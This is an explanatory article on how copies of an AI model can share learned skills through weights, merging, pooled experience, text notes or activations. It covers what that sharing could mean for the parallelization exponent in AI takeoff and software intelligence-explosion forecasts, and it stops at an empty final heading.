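# Skill Sharing Among AI Copies and the Speed of AI Research

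## How an AI system's skills are stored and copied

Skill sharing among AI copies is the transfer of something learned by one running copy of an AI model to other copies of the same model. People share skills by teaching, writing things down and working side by side, which takes time and loses detail. An AI model is software that its developer can duplicate exactly, so AI copies can share skills in some ways that people cannot. The subject draws interest mainly because it could affect AI research. Once a company has one AI system that can do a researcher's job, it can run many copies of it at once.

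Forecasters use the word takeoff for the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it. AI 2027's *Takeoff Forecast*, part of a detailed scenario of the near future, dates the start of takeoff to when an AI system can do any coding task that the best engineer at a leading AI company does, only faster and more cheaply. AI systems would do much of the research after that, so the length of takeoff depends on how much a large number of AI researchers can get done together. If a thousand copies mostly rediscover each other's findings or wait for the same hardware, they achieve far less than their number suggests. Forecasting models represent this loss with a single number, the parallelization exponent. The loss might shrink if each copy could start from what all the others had learned. This may soon matter in practice. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5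 Timelines Update*, report an estimate by the evaluation group METR that the AI company Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as it historically did, with perhaps 80% of the speed-up due to AI. They now think that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown.

### Weights, copies and context

A language model is a neural network, a very large set of simple units with connections between them. Each connection has a weight, a number that sets how strongly one unit's activity influences another's. Kimi K3, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion weights, according to LMSYS's *SGLang and Miles Add Day-0 Support for Kimi K3* (2026). Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*, an explainer from an AI news outlet, describes how the weights start out random and training gradually adjusts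 them until the network produces useful behavior. What the model has learned is spread across the whole network, so an engineer can't find the few lines that hold one skill and paste them into another program, as one might with ordinary software.

A copy, or instance, is one running session of a model. A server can load the weights once and run many copies from them, all with the same trained skills. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), lists lossless replication among the advantages of digital over biological intelligence. An operator can duplicate a system's memory state as well as its program, and can therefore start a new copy from the exact point another has reached, or halt a copy and resume it later.

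The copies differ in their context, the text each can refer to while it works. Anthropic's *Glossary* compares the context window, the maximum amount of this text, to a "working memory". Anthropic's flagship models hold up to a million tokens (words or pieces of words), or about three copies of *Moby-Dick*, according to the company's tutorial *How context affects Claude's performance and cost*. When a conversation nears that limit, the software asks the model for a summary and continues from that summary, which may leave out details. A copy can also save notes to a file for a later copy to read at the start of a new session.

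A copy has two kinds of knowledge. Every copy has what the model learned in training in every session, because it is stored in the weights. Each copy also has its own context, which holds what it has read or worked out since its session began and isn't shared with other copies. A copy might spend an afternoon figuring out how a company's database is organized and get better at answering questions about it without any change to its weights. Developers normally freeze the weights when they release a model. If a chatbot seems to remember a returning user, the software has stored the earlier chats in a separate database and looks them up, according to Transformer.

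Knowledge can still help a model a lot when it is in the context but not in the weights. In *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?*, Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues (2026) gave a small open model 109 tasks in four settings: a code repository, a suite of apps, a simulated laboratory and a database. The model did the tasks in each setting in sequence, so experience with early tasks could help with later ones. It succeeded 28.8% of the time on average without memory and 49.4% with records of its past attempts in context. That was a bigger gain than weight training gave by itself, and the two together reached 51.6%. With the records in context, the model looked fewer things up, presumably because it already had the answers, but it also often skipped inspecting and checking the task at hand. Adding weight training partly restored the checking. The study tested one small model on short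 runs of 21 to 44 tasks, so the ranking of these methods may not hold elsewhere.

Getting a lesson into an existing model's weights takes more training. Fine-tuning does this with a narrower set of data or tasks than the original training. Full fine-tuning adjusts every weight. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, needs less computing power because it leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of additional ones. These add-ons are usually around 1% of the model's size, according to *Serving Heterogeneous LoRA Adapters in Distributed LLM Inference Systems* (2025), and an operator can attach many different ones to the same base model.

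Training on something new also tends to overwrite what the weights held before, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. The more an update changes the model, the more it forgets, as *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) notes from earlier work. Low-rank updates change it less. Continual learning, which means gaining lasting new skills during use without losing old ones, remains hard. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) tested ways of teaching a small model three unrelated subjects in turn: using software tools, answering financial questions and answering biology questions. One method, which rewrites the model's instructions without changing its weights, improved the financial score by almost 40%. Nearly all of that gain was gone after the biology stage, so forgetting can happen even when the weights stay the same. The only method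 that finished at or above its starting score in all three subjects was a form of distillation, which means training one model to imitate the outputs of another. Here the model imitated its own earlier version while it learned the new subject. The same family of methods had trouble replacing outdated facts, perhaps because imitating an earlier version also preserves its mistakes.

### Four ways to pass on a skill

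Suppose one copy has become good at finding a certain kind of bug in training code. Its developer could spread that skill in four ways.

The most direct way to share a skill is to copy the weights, provided that the copy learned the skill through training. If it only worked out the trick during a session, its weights contain nothing new to copy. The developer sends either the full set of weights or just the add-on, and the receiving servers load the weights in the layout their chips use. For an add-on, Mind Lab's *MinT* (2026) describes exporting it in a form that the serving software can read, checking that it matches the base model already on the servers, and loading it. While a model reads, it caches intermediate results to avoid processing the same text again. Results from the old weights do not fit the new ones, so the system in the *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) clears this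 cache at each update.

Copying weights preserves the skill completely, apart from some rounding if the servers store numbers at lower precision. But the incoming weights replace the receiving copy's own, so if that copy had meanwhile trained itself to be good at something else, it loses that skill. Copying therefore can't combine what two copies learned separately.

Developers can try to combine what different copies have learned by combining their weight changes. Copies with identical weights can train on different examples, and each can calculate how it would adjust every weight. As Genewein and colleagues note, such copies can share the average of those adjustments, and if all of them apply it they remain identical. Merging instead combines models into one after they have been fine-tuned separately. Both methods transfer weight changes and require none of the other copies' training data.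 But changes that help with one task may interfere with another, so someone has to test a merged model on all the skills it is supposed to have before other copies can rely on it.

With pooled experience, the copies send in records of what they did and what followed, and the developer trains a model on all of them. *WeightBridge* (Jiang, Hsia and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual loop in reinforcement learning, or training by trial and reward. Many workers running the model generate attempts, a separate set of machines scores them and updates the weights, and the new weights go back to all the workers. The weight training in the experiment by Mirtaheri and colleagues was a small example of this. The model made sixteen attempts at a task in parallel, and one of the two training methods made it more likely to act as it had in the attempts that scored above the group's average.

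Models can learn less from records than hoped. *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* found that varied examples of a new fact helped a model answer unseen questions about it more than strict repetition did, so a thousand near-identical records may add little. Genewein and colleagues caution that watching someone else's decisions may not provide enough information to learn how to make them. For example, a record might show that a copy opened the right file but omit the clue that pointed to it.

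The last way, which needs no training, is for one copy to write down what it found and another to read it. According to *Augment the Cache, Replace the Activation* (2026), agents in deployed systems of several cooperating models communicate only through text. The receiving copy has to find the note and use part of its context window to hold it, and it gets only what the first copy managed to put into words. The note helps only while it stays in context.

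A copy could instead share its activations, the intermediate numbers it computes as it reads, usually as the cache mentioned above. Copies of the same model can share these caches directly, but different models generally need some translation between them, as *See What I See, Know What I Think* (2026) explains. Even two copies of one base model usually can't share caches if they carry different add-ons, because a cache computed under one add-on is generally invalid under another, according to *How Are Multi-Adapter LLM Serving Systems Evaluated?* (2026).

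So far, passing activations between copies looks more like a way to save rereading than a way to teach more than text can. In *When Does Latent Communication Pay?*, Cheng, Das and Ramnath (2026) had one copy read a short list of invented pairings and pass its cache to a second copy, which then answered a four-choice question about the list. The second copy got nearly every answer right. With a cache from an irrelevant list it got 23–25%, about what guessing would give, so the relevant cache did carry the information. But on standard math and science tests, where the receiver could have solved the problem alone, a cache from the wrong question did about as well as the right one. In the main family of models they tested, any difference was smaller than 2.8 percentage points. *Augment the Cache, Replace the Activation* cites a controlled study in which this kind of communication matched text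 but never beat it. Passing activations also leaves no transcript that a person could check.

### How long sharing takes

Sharing between AI copies, which people often call instant, takes time that depends on the amount of data and the speed of the link. For illustration, a model with a trillion weights at two bytes each takes up 2 terabytes, which a link carrying 50 gigabytes per second would transfer in about 40 seconds. A 10-gigabyte add-on, half a percent of the model's size, would take 0.2 seconds over the same link.

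Real systems take less than the example's 40 seconds because they use many links at once. Prime Intellect's *GLM-5.2 RL weight transfer in 4 seconds using NIXL and ModelExpress* (2026) reports moving 1.6 terabytes of weights to 32 chips, each with a link of that speed, in a median of 3.9 seconds, including the time to pause and restart the model. The company's older method took 86.1 seconds. LMSYS's *Updating 1T parameters in seconds* (2026) describes a similar improvement for another trillion-weight model, from 53 seconds to 7.2. *SparseRL-Sync* (2026) shrinks the data by up to about 100 times without loss, which could cut the example's 40 seconds to about 0.4.

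At these speeds, the fixed steps start to matter more than the size of the file. An add-on can be less than a hundredth of the model's size, but Mind Lab found that sending only the add-on made the handoff 18.3 times faster for a model with 4 billion weights and only 2.85 times faster for one with 30 billion. Small delays add up when a developer sends new weights after every training update. Jiang and colleagues found that chips in one production system sat idle for up to 27% of the running time, waiting for weights to arrive.

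For research, though, the relevant measure is the sharing delay, the time between one copy learning something and all copies being able to use it. Moving the weights takes up little of this time. A single practice attempt at a long coding task can take up to a few hours, according to Prime Intellect, and one training step for a trillion-weight model takes the company a little under five minutes. If a skill needed a hundred such steps (an invented figure, since the number surely varies a lot), training would take around eight hours, and sending the finished weights to all the other copies would take about four seconds. Sharing a skill as text is quicker because it skips the training, and another copy can use a note as soon as it has read it. But every new copy has to read the note again.

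Checking new weights also takes time, and faster links don't shorten it. Training that adds a skill may also remove an old one or introduce unwanted behavior. The computer scientist Yejin Choi, quoted in Transformer, warned that if models keep learning after release, "all the safety tests that we did previously may not be valid anymore." A developer who takes this warning seriously has to repeat at least some of the tests before releasing each update. Any mistake the tests miss will reach every copy as quickly as the new skill does.

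## The argument that AI copies could pool what they learn

The idea that digital minds could hand skills to one another is older than today's language models. In *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds* (2012), Kaj Sotala surveyed the advantages that an artificial general intelligence, or an upload of a human brain, might have over people. Some, such as faster hardware, would make a single mind more capable. Sotala listed copyability, perfect co-operation, improved communication and transfer of skills as advantages for groups of minds. In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (2020), Shulman and Bostrom also considered minds that could be mass-produced, but they asked the ethical question of what would follow if such minds had stronger claims to resources and influence than any human has.

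Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, argued that copies of a network with identical weights can pool what they learn by sharing their weight updates. The machine learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt, who credits Hinton with the argument, gave a numerical example in 2023. In it, ChatGPT talks with millions of users at once and learns from each conversation. A central server averages the resulting weight changes and applies them to every copy. A million copies talking for one hour would collect 114 years of conversation, more than anyone has in a lifetime.

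*A collective AI via lifelong learning and sharing at the edge* (Soltoggio, Ben-Iwhiwhu and colleagues, 2024) proposes a looser arrangement, in which many agents run on separate devices with no central authority. Each agent keeps learning throughout its life and requests knowledge from the others when it needs it. The agents are meant to differ, because a varied group can hold more knowledge than one agent and loses less when some members fail. The paper proposes measuring the benefit of sharing by how much better *n* agents perform than one agent in the same time, and by how much sooner the group reaches a given level of performance. The gain could be more or less than *n*-fold. The paper leaves open what the agents should share and when, and how an agent could tell which lessons from thousands of others are relevant to it.

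Dwarkesh Patel's *What fully automated firms will look like* (2025), an essay that the podcaster developed with the researchers Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, applies the argument to companies. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, gets filtered reports and can't absorb everything that hundreds of teams know. Patel imagines a central AI, "mega-Sundar", which keeps sending out specialized copies of itself and reabsorbing what they have learned. It might reabsorb this knowledge through written summaries, shared internal representations or direct edits to its weights. Patel expects the process to preserve even tacit knowledge, which people struggle to put into words. He was only 25% sure that the essay roughly described how such firms will work.

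In June 2026, Genewein and colleagues included the sharing of experience in a table of digital intelligence's advantages over biological intelligence. They expect all of these advantages to grow with more computing power. People pass on culture by compressing what they know into words, from which listeners have to reconstruct it. AI systems that can share experience more directly might eventually develop their culture much faster than people do.

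Set out in steps, the argument runs as follows.

1. A developer can run a very large number of copies of one AI model.
2. The copies do different work, so they learn different things.
3. The developer can collect what each copy learns and pass it to all the others quickly and cheaply.
4. The lessons add up: what one copy learns is useful to the others, and new lessons don't overwrite old ones.

Therefore, the copies together gain skills far faster than a person could, and faster than an equally large group of people could.

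Few people would dispute that developers can run many copies. The copies can share lessons quickly once those lessons are in the weights, though the training that puts them there may take hours. It is much less certain that the copies will learn different things and that what they learn will combine into a larger gain. Steinhardt's estimate depends heavily on both assumptions.

### 2,500 years of learning in a day

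Steinhardt noted that training a model takes far more computing than running it, so whoever trains a model also has the hardware to run many copies. Training GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, took about 3.1 × 10²³ arithmetic operations. Producing one token takes about 3.5 × 10¹¹, so the same amount of computing could produce roughly 9 × 10¹¹ tokens. Steinhardt assumed that people think at about 380 words, or 500 tokens, a minute, which makes that output equal to some 3,400 years of human thought. For a large model in 2030, he projected 1.8 million years, with a range of 400,000 to 10 million. The figure is higher mainly because such a model would train on much more data.

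If the training run lasts 1.2 years, hardware that can do 1.8 million years of thinking in that time can run 1.5 million copies at human speed. Steinhardt rounded this down to a million. If a million copies each learn for a day, together they gain a million days of experience, or about 2,700 years, which he gave as 2,500.

He also estimated the number of copies from the number of users, since a company with a million people querying its model at any moment must be able to run a million copies. ChatGPT had about 13 million daily users in January 2023. If each requested a few minutes' worth of text, the total was around 50,000 days' worth of text a day. Twentyfold growth, to 250 million daily users or more, would raise that to a million days' worth. Usage in 2026 is probably higher than that. Genewein and colleagues mention the cost of "serving billions of users", although they don't say how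 many people use any one service on a given day. At Steinhardt's rate of use, a service with a billion daily users would generate almost four million days' worth of text a day.

So a million copies seems a reasonable number, and perhaps a low one. But both calculations count how much text the copies could produce, not how much they could learn. To get 2,500 years of learning, one has to assume that each copy learns as much in a day as a person does, and that nothing is lost when the lessons are combined. Steinhardt defended the second assumption by noting that "batch sizes in the millions are routine in practice".

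### How many updates are worth averaging

A batch is the set of examples that a model learns from before its weights change. For each example, the training software calculates a gradient, which gives the direction to nudge every weight to improve the model's performance on that example. It then averages the gradients over the batch and changes the weights once. If a million copies share their updates, each copy supplies part of one very large batch.

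Each gradient points partly in a direction that would help in general and partly in a direction specific to that one example. Averaging cancels out the specific part, much as polling more voters shrinks a poll's error. As with voters, once there are enough copies, adding more barely changes the result.

McCandlish, Kaplan and Amodei (2018), in *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training*, worked out roughly where this happens. They defined a quantity called the gradient noise scale, which in its simple form is

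B_noise = tr(Σ) / |G|²

Here G is the true gradient, the one that an average over all possible examples would give, and |G|² is its squared length. Σ describes how much the gradients of single examples vary, and tr(Σ) adds up that variation over all the weights. The noise scale is thus a ratio of noise to signal. (The full version also takes into account how sharply the model's error curves in each direction.) If the developer chooses the best step size, an update from a batch of size B makes this much progress:

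progress = maximum progress / (1 + B_noise / B)

An update achieves 9% of the maximum when the batch is one tenth the size of the noise scale, 50% when the two are equal, 91% when the batch is ten times larger, and 99.9% when it is a thousand times larger. Increasing the batch from ten times the noise scale to a thousand times takes a hundred times as many examples per update and makes each update only about a tenth more useful.

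The corresponding quantity for a whole training run is the critical batch size, which is the smallest number of examples that can bring a model to a given level divided by the smallest number of updates that can. A run at this batch size needs twice the minimum number of updates and twice the minimum number of examples. At ten times this size, it needs only 1.1 times the minimum number of updates but 11 times the minimum number of examples.

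McCandlish and colleagues found critical batch sizes from 20, for a small image model, to over 10 million, for the five-against-five version of the video game Dota 2. The Dota figure is weaker support for Steinhardt's point about batches in the millions than it may seem, because it counts single observations of the game, not separate players. The Dota team had earlier filled batches of over a million time steps from only tens of thousands of games running in parallel.

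Batch sizes for language models can mislead in the same way when they are counted in tokens. In *Critical Batch Size Revisited*, Merrill, Arora and colleagues (2025) saved two models at various points in their initial training, continued from each point with different batch sizes, and looked for the largest size that did no harm. This limit started near zero, rose quickly and leveled off at around 4,096 documents of 4,096 tokens each. That is about 17 million tokens, but if each copy contributed one document, 4,096 copies would fill the batch. They also found that the noise scale underestimated the limit by several orders of magnitude, so the formula is more useful for explaining why a limit exists than for predicting its size.

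The critical batch size rises slowly as a model trains on more data. *Power Lines* cites an earlier fit for a small model, in which the critical size grows with the number of training tokens raised to the power 0.47. By that rule, ten times as much data allows a batch only about three times as large. Beyond the critical size, doubling the batch cuts the number of updates by far less than half, according to *How to Allocate Your Tokens?* (2026).

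Reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from its own attempts, is closer to what working copies would do. In *When Do Larger Batches Help Scale LLM Reinforcement Learning?*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 30 billion weights on math problems. With batches of anywhere from 1,024 to 8,192 attempts, the model reached the target score after about 123,000 attempts, so larger batches in this range cut the number of updates from 120 to 15 without requiring more attempts. With batches of 16,384, it needed 1.6 times as many attempts and still took 12 updates. Doubling the batch again cut the updates to six, so additional copies still saved some steps. In *Two Clocks*, Li, Quan and colleagues (2026) used a much smaller model and made eight updates from each batch. They inferred a critical batch size of about 9,000 attempts when each update changed the weights only a little,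 and about 2,000 at ten times that learning rate.

If a million copies each finished one attempt, they would fill about 120 batches of 8,192 attempts. The developer could average all million attempts into a single update, which would be only modestly better than an update from a small fraction of them. Or it could make 120 updates in a row, but after the first, the remaining attempts would come from an outdated version of the model.

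The limit could be much higher for research than for math problems. McCandlish and colleagues expected it to be higher when tasks are harder and when rewards are rare or long delayed, and both are true of research. To make good use of every attempt, a developer could also divide the million copies into about a hundred groups, each learning a different skill with its own weights. It would then have to merge the results, which can damage the separate skills.

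### Parallel days and consecutive years

Even if averaging lost nothing, a million copies each learning for a day would differ from one learner studying for 2,500 years. Someone who studies a subject for decades chooses what to look at next based on everything they have learned so far, but a million copies that start on Monday morning with the same weights cannot build on Monday's discoveries until the developer has shared them.

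Suppose that a field consists of 365 lessons, each of which takes a day and requires the one before. A million copies would need a year to learn them all, the same as one copy. Sharing can even slow the learning down. If the developer spends eight hours training each lesson into the weights before any copy starts the next, learning the field takes sixteen months. Most fields fall somewhere between this strict order and a collection of unrelated facts, and the value of additional copies depends on where a field falls.

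Many copies will also learn the same thing. If a job has 100,000 equally common lessons, and a million copies each work for a day and learn one of them at random, together they will find nearly all of the lessons. But ten copies on average will have found each one, so about 900,000 of the million days add nothing new. In real work some lessons come up much more often than others, which increases the overlap. People probably also ask a chatbot the kinds of questions they expect it to answer well, so its copies get less practice where they need it most.

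Copies of one model may overlap more than people would, since they start with the same knowledge and blind spots. Genewein and colleagues observe that groups of people do better than individuals because they get more done at once and because their members have different specialties. They consider it an open question how far many instances of one model, perhaps with different instructions, can benefit from variety. Sharing may reduce that variety, because the copies become alike again every time the developer gives them all the same new weights. The varied collective that Soltoggio and colleagues propose would avoid this, but it would lose the easy exchange of updates that identical weights allow.

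It isn't clear that copies should share everything they can. Patel suggests in a footnote that AI firms may want their systems to keep communicating in discrete tokens, because having to compress a thought turns information into insight. Genewein and colleagues relate a similar argument by N. Lawrence that people form deep models of the world partly because they can communicate so little of what they know. A system that could communicate much more might never need to form such abstractions. Both arguments are speculative, and training on human text seems to give language models many human abstractions anyway.

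These objections have good replies. Breadth is very valuable when lessons are rare and independent of one another. A single engineer, however experienced, will almost never meet a software fault that shows up once in a million sessions, but a million copies that each work one session a day will meet it about once a day. Patel compares the copies to Tesla's driving software, which can learn from the records of millions of drivers. For knowledge of this kind, a million parallel days may be better than 2,500 years of one worker's experience. When several copies learn the same lesson, the repetition isn't all waste, because it helps distinguish a method that works from one that succeeded by luck.

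A developer can also run fewer copies at higher speed. Steinhardt expected models in 2030 to run at about five times human speed. He calculated that an operator could make each copy another 25 times faster, or 125 times as fast as a person, by giving up four fifths of the total output. Hardware that could otherwise do the thinking of a million people would then run only 1,600 copies. Together they would do about 550 years of thinking a day instead of 2,700, but each copy would do about four months of consecutive thinking in that day. The faster copies would be a far better use of the hardware for learning a subject in which each lesson builds on the last.

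However, speed helps only with lessons that a copy can learn by thinking. If the next step depends on an experiment that takes a week, a faster copy still has to wait a week. Genewein and colleagues expect such waits to slow AI researchers too, since they would have to run larger and larger experiments.

### Learning from another copy's record

Genewein and colleagues' caution about learning from someone else's decisions comes from *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021), which explains the problem with a game. One of two boxes holds a prize and the other a frog, with equal chances of either arrangement. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box. A model then trains on records of which box the expert opened and what was inside, but not of what the expert knew.

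The model correctly learns from these records that the expert opens each box half of the time and that the box the expert opens always contains the prize. When the model plays the game itself, it imitates the expert by picking either box with equal probability, then predicts with certainty that it will find the prize. In fact it finds a frog half of the time. The expert's choice was evidence of where the prize was, because the expert knew. The model treats its own choice as the same kind of evidence, though it chose at random. In the notation of causal statistics, the records give P(prize | action) = 1, the chance of a prize when one sees the expert act. The model needed P(prize | do(action)) = ½, the chance of a prize when it acts without the expert's information.

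The same mistake can make a model keep repeating a bad choice. Ortega and colleagues simulated a game with five slot machines. The best one paid out 75% of the time and the others 25%, and an expert who knew the best machine chose it 60% of the time. They had a model imitate this expert for twenty rounds without telling it which machine was best. When the model took its own past choices as evidence, it tended to repeat them, and in two of the three runs shown it settled on a wrong machine. When it learned only from the payouts, it tried more of the machines and came to favor the best one.

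Ortega and colleagues pointed out that the problem would remain even in a dataset that contained every possible sequence of actions and results, because the expert's hidden knowledge shaped all of them. They called learning to act from recordings alone an open problem, and warned that a model will grow more confident in its biases if its own text goes back into its training data. A developer who pools the writings of a million copies without checking them against results would be doing something similar.

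The problem is much easier to avoid with AI copies than with people. It arises only when the expert acted on something the record leaves out. An engineer may draw on years of half-remembered experience, but a copy's choice depends on its weights, its context and perhaps some random numbers, all of which the developer can save. If the record includes everything the copy had read when it acted, it leaves out nothing relevant. The risk returns if the developer shortens the records to save space or removes private information from them, or if the copy that acted had a different add-on from the copy that learns. Ortega and colleagues expect the effect to be small in the many settings where the observations reveal most of what the expert knew.

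Copies can also learn from results instead of from each other's choices, as in reinforcement learning. A player who learns from results in the box game soon finds out about the frog.

Ortega and colleagues describe another remedy, called counterfactual teaching. The learner picks an action, and the expert then shows what it would have done at the same point. Training scores the learner on how much probability it gave the expert's choice. In the box game, the learner would learn to give each box equal odds without coming to believe that its own pick reveals the prize. The method requires an expert who is available throughout training and knows what the learner can't see. Human experts are rarely available for that long, but a developer who has saved an expert copy can run it again whenever a learner needs it.

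## How takeoff models count AI researchers, and where shared learning would enter

Most numerical forecasts of takeoff adapt an equation economists use for technological progress. Forecasters replace the human researchers with AI copies and usually keep the equation's discount for working in parallel, which may be too large for copies that pool what they learn. Pooling might also make each copy a better researcher over time, a separate effect that would need its own change to the equation.

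The details matter most for a software intelligence explosion, in which AI speeds up progress by improving its own software while computing hardware stays fixed. Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, simulate one that begins when AI can do all of an AI company's research. They think there is about a 60% chance that it would compress more than three years of AI progress, at recent rates, into less than one year, and about a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten years of progress into the same period. They call their model a back-of-the-envelope calculation and put little faith in the exact numbers.

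### The equation behind the forecasts

The economist Charles Jones introduced the basic equation in 1995 to explain growth in whole economies. Davidson and Houlden's version for AI software comes to this:

growth rate of software = constant × L^(λα) × C^(λ(1−α)) ÷ S^β

S is the level of the software, which covers everything that improves AI other than more computing power, such as algorithms, data and fine-tuning. Davidson and Houlden count software as doubled when an improvement is worth as much as running twice as many copies on the same chips. L is the cognitive labor that goes into research. C is the computing power available for experiments, which they hold constant. The exponents have these meanings:

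- α is the weight of labor relative to experiments. Davidson and Houlden set it at 0.5, so the two count equally.
- λ is the parallelization exponent. If it is 1, twice as many researchers do twice as much research. If it is 0.6, they do only about 1.5 times as much, because some of them duplicate work or wait for one another.
- β describes how quickly improvements get harder to find. If it is 0.25, each doubling of software cuts the growth rate by 16% when nothing else changes.

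Once AI does all the research, better software also means more research labor, so L rises in proportion to S. A doubling of software then has two opposing effects. The extra labor multiplies the growth rate by 2^(λα), and the harder search for ideas divides it by 2^β. That gives

next doubling time = last doubling time × 2^(β − λα)

Each doubling takes less time than the last if λα is greater than β. Forecasters usually write this condition as r > 1, where r = λα/β, the returns to research effort, is the number of times software doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* gives the same threshold, above which the equation reaches infinity in a finite time. Real software presumably has some limit, so Davidson and Houlden add a ceiling. In their simulation, r falls by the same amount with every doubling and reaches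 zero at the ceiling, so progress can speed up for a while and then slow down.

The history of AI gives some evidence about r. Suppose that labor and software have both grown at steady rates while the computing power for experiments stayed the same. The benefit of the extra labor must then have just offset the growing difficulty of finding improvements, so

λα × growth rate of labor = β × growth rate of software

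and r is simply the growth rate of software divided by that of labor. Davidson and Houlden start from an estimate of 1.4 for image-recognition software. They double it to 2.8, because a more efficient training method also lets a developer train a more capable model. Improvements made after the main training run, such as fine-tuning, bring it to 4. They then lower it to 3, because computing power for experiments has been growing and would stop growing in their scenario, and to 1.7, because researchers would no longer get the easy gains that come with each new scale of hardware. Finally they subtract 0.5 on the expectation that returns will worsen by 2030. The result is 1.2, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. The starting point is a measurement, but judgment has more influence on the final number.

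Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, questions whether a single r is enough. In the standard equation, enough weak researchers can always replace a strong one. This implies that some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli therefore separates efficiency (how much research AI does per unit of computing on tasks it can already do) from capability (the share of research tasks it can do at all). Progress keeps accelerating only if the returns on both exceed 1. Tadepalli's central estimates are 1.07 for efficiency and 3.45 for capability, and an explosion occurs in 49% of the simulations.

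Efficiency returns are so close to the threshold that a small change in λ could decide the outcome. λ multiplies both of Tadepalli's returns, so if sharing raised it by a tenth and changed nothing else, efficiency returns would rise from 1.07 to about 1.18. But that increase is much smaller than the uncertainty in the estimate, which has a 95% range of 0.45 to 2.52.

### Choosing a value for λ

Davidson's 2023 takeoff model used a λ of 0.7. Davidson and Houlden use 0.6 and say in a footnote that they are "not aware of good evidence" about it. The AI Futures Model, the successor to the model behind AI 2027, uses about 0.5 for coding labor.

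Davidson has also suggested a median of 0.4 for λ in an online discussion, and mentioned that another researcher saw some evidence for values as low as 0.2. A second forecaster found such low values hard to believe. With λ at 0.4, a thousand average researchers at OpenAI would achieve only as much as one of them working 16 times as fast, because 1,000^0.4 is about 16. With λ at 0.2, the figure would be about 4. The second forecaster found 0.4 more plausible for smaller changes, such as going from 100 researchers to 1,000, and preferred about 0.55. The two may have been discussing different quantities, since one meant only the loss from working in parallel and suspected that the other's number also included the limits scarce computing power puts on research.

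This confusion is easy to fall into because the historical record shows only how fast labor and software grew. That gives r, the ratio of λα to β, but not λ separately. With α at 0.5, r is 1.2 if λ is 0.6 and β is 0.25, which means researchers get in each other's way a good deal. But r is also about 1.2 if λ is 1 and β is 0.42, which means researchers don't get in each other's way at all, but ideas get harder to find more quickly. Both cases fit the same history. Tadepalli likewise finds that the data on AI progress can't identify λ separately.

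Even a perfect measurement of λ for human researchers might not apply to AI copies. When a field grows quickly, employers have to pay more and hire less able people, and both can look like losses from working in parallel if one measures research by spending or by headcount. Davidson has argued that the penalty for parallel work should therefore be smaller for AI, since the millionth copy of a model is as good as the first. But copies of one model lack the variety of a human team. The first difference would raise λ for AI and the second would lower it, and neither depends on whether the copies share what they learn.

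### What perfect sharing would add

Davidson and Houlden give an example that shows how much λ matters. They imagine AI that can replace each human researcher with 30 equally capable systems, each thinking 30 times as fast. They apply λ only to the number of researchers, since a researcher who thinks faster doesn't create more people to coordinate. The increase in numbers multiplies the pace of software progress by 30^(0.6 × 0.5), or 2.8, and the increase in speed multiplies it by 30^0.5, or 5.5. Together, the two increases make progress about 15 times as fast.

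If sharing removed the whole loss in efficiency from working in parallel, λ would become 1. Davidson and Houlden did not calculate this case, so the last two columns of the table are a new calculation using their formulas.

| | λ = 0.6, β = 0.25 | λ = 1, β = 0.25 | λ = 1, β = 0.42 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed-up from 30 times as many researchers | 2.8 | 5.5 | 5.5 |
| Speed-up from thinking 30 times as fast | 5.5 | 5.5 | 5.5 |
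| Total initial speed-up | 15 | 30 | 30 |
| Returns to research effort (r) | 1.2 | 2 | 1.2 |
| How much less time each doubling takes than the last | 3% | 16% | 6% |
| Software doublings before the pace of progress doubles | 20 | 4 | 12 |

In the middle case, the initial speed-up doubles from 15 to 30, and progress then accelerates much more sharply. The acceleration would also last longer. If r falls steadily to zero as software approaches its limit, progress speeds up only until r drops to 1, which happens after a sixth of the possible doublings if r starts at 1.2 and after half of them if it starts at 2.

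The last two columns differ in the reason for the higher λ. If human researchers have a λ of 0.6 and sharing gives AI copies a λ of 1, β should stay at 0.25, because AI copies would be searching for the same improvements as people. This is the case described in the argument about pooled learning. But λ might instead have been close to 1 for people as well. Then β must have been higher than Davidson and Houlden thought, because otherwise software would have improved faster than it did. With both values higher, r stays at 1.2. So we can learn little about r from evidence that many AI copies work well together, unless it also shows that they do so better than people.

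All the values in the middle column fall within Davidson and Houlden's ranges. They draw the initial speed-up from 2 to 32, r from 0.4 to 3.6, and the product λα, which is 0.5 here, from 0.15 to 0.6. Perfect sharing would therefore make their faster scenarios more likely, but it wouldn't produce an explosion of a kind they had ruled out. Their median initial speed-up is 8, lower than the 15 in the example, partly because weaker AI systems would already have found the easier improvements.

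The benefit of a higher λ also grows with the number of copies. Raising λ from 0.6 to 1 multiplies progress by N^0.2, where N is how many times more researchers there are, so progress rises by a factor of 2 when N is 30 and about 16 when N is a million. The larger figure is much less believable, because a λ of 1 would mean that a million copies almost never duplicate each other's work, even though they start with the same weights.

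Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, defines λ as at most 1, and so does Tadepalli. A λ of 1 represents perfect sharing in the sense that many copies are as good as a single very fast researcher with the same total output. For example, 30 researchers running at 30 times the speed would make progress 30 times as fast, and so would one researcher running at 900 times the speed, since 900^0.5 is 30. Perfect sharing in this sense only removes the loss from working in parallel. The possibility that a thousand copies could each become better than any of them would have become alone has to be represented elsewhere in the model.

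### What the models already include

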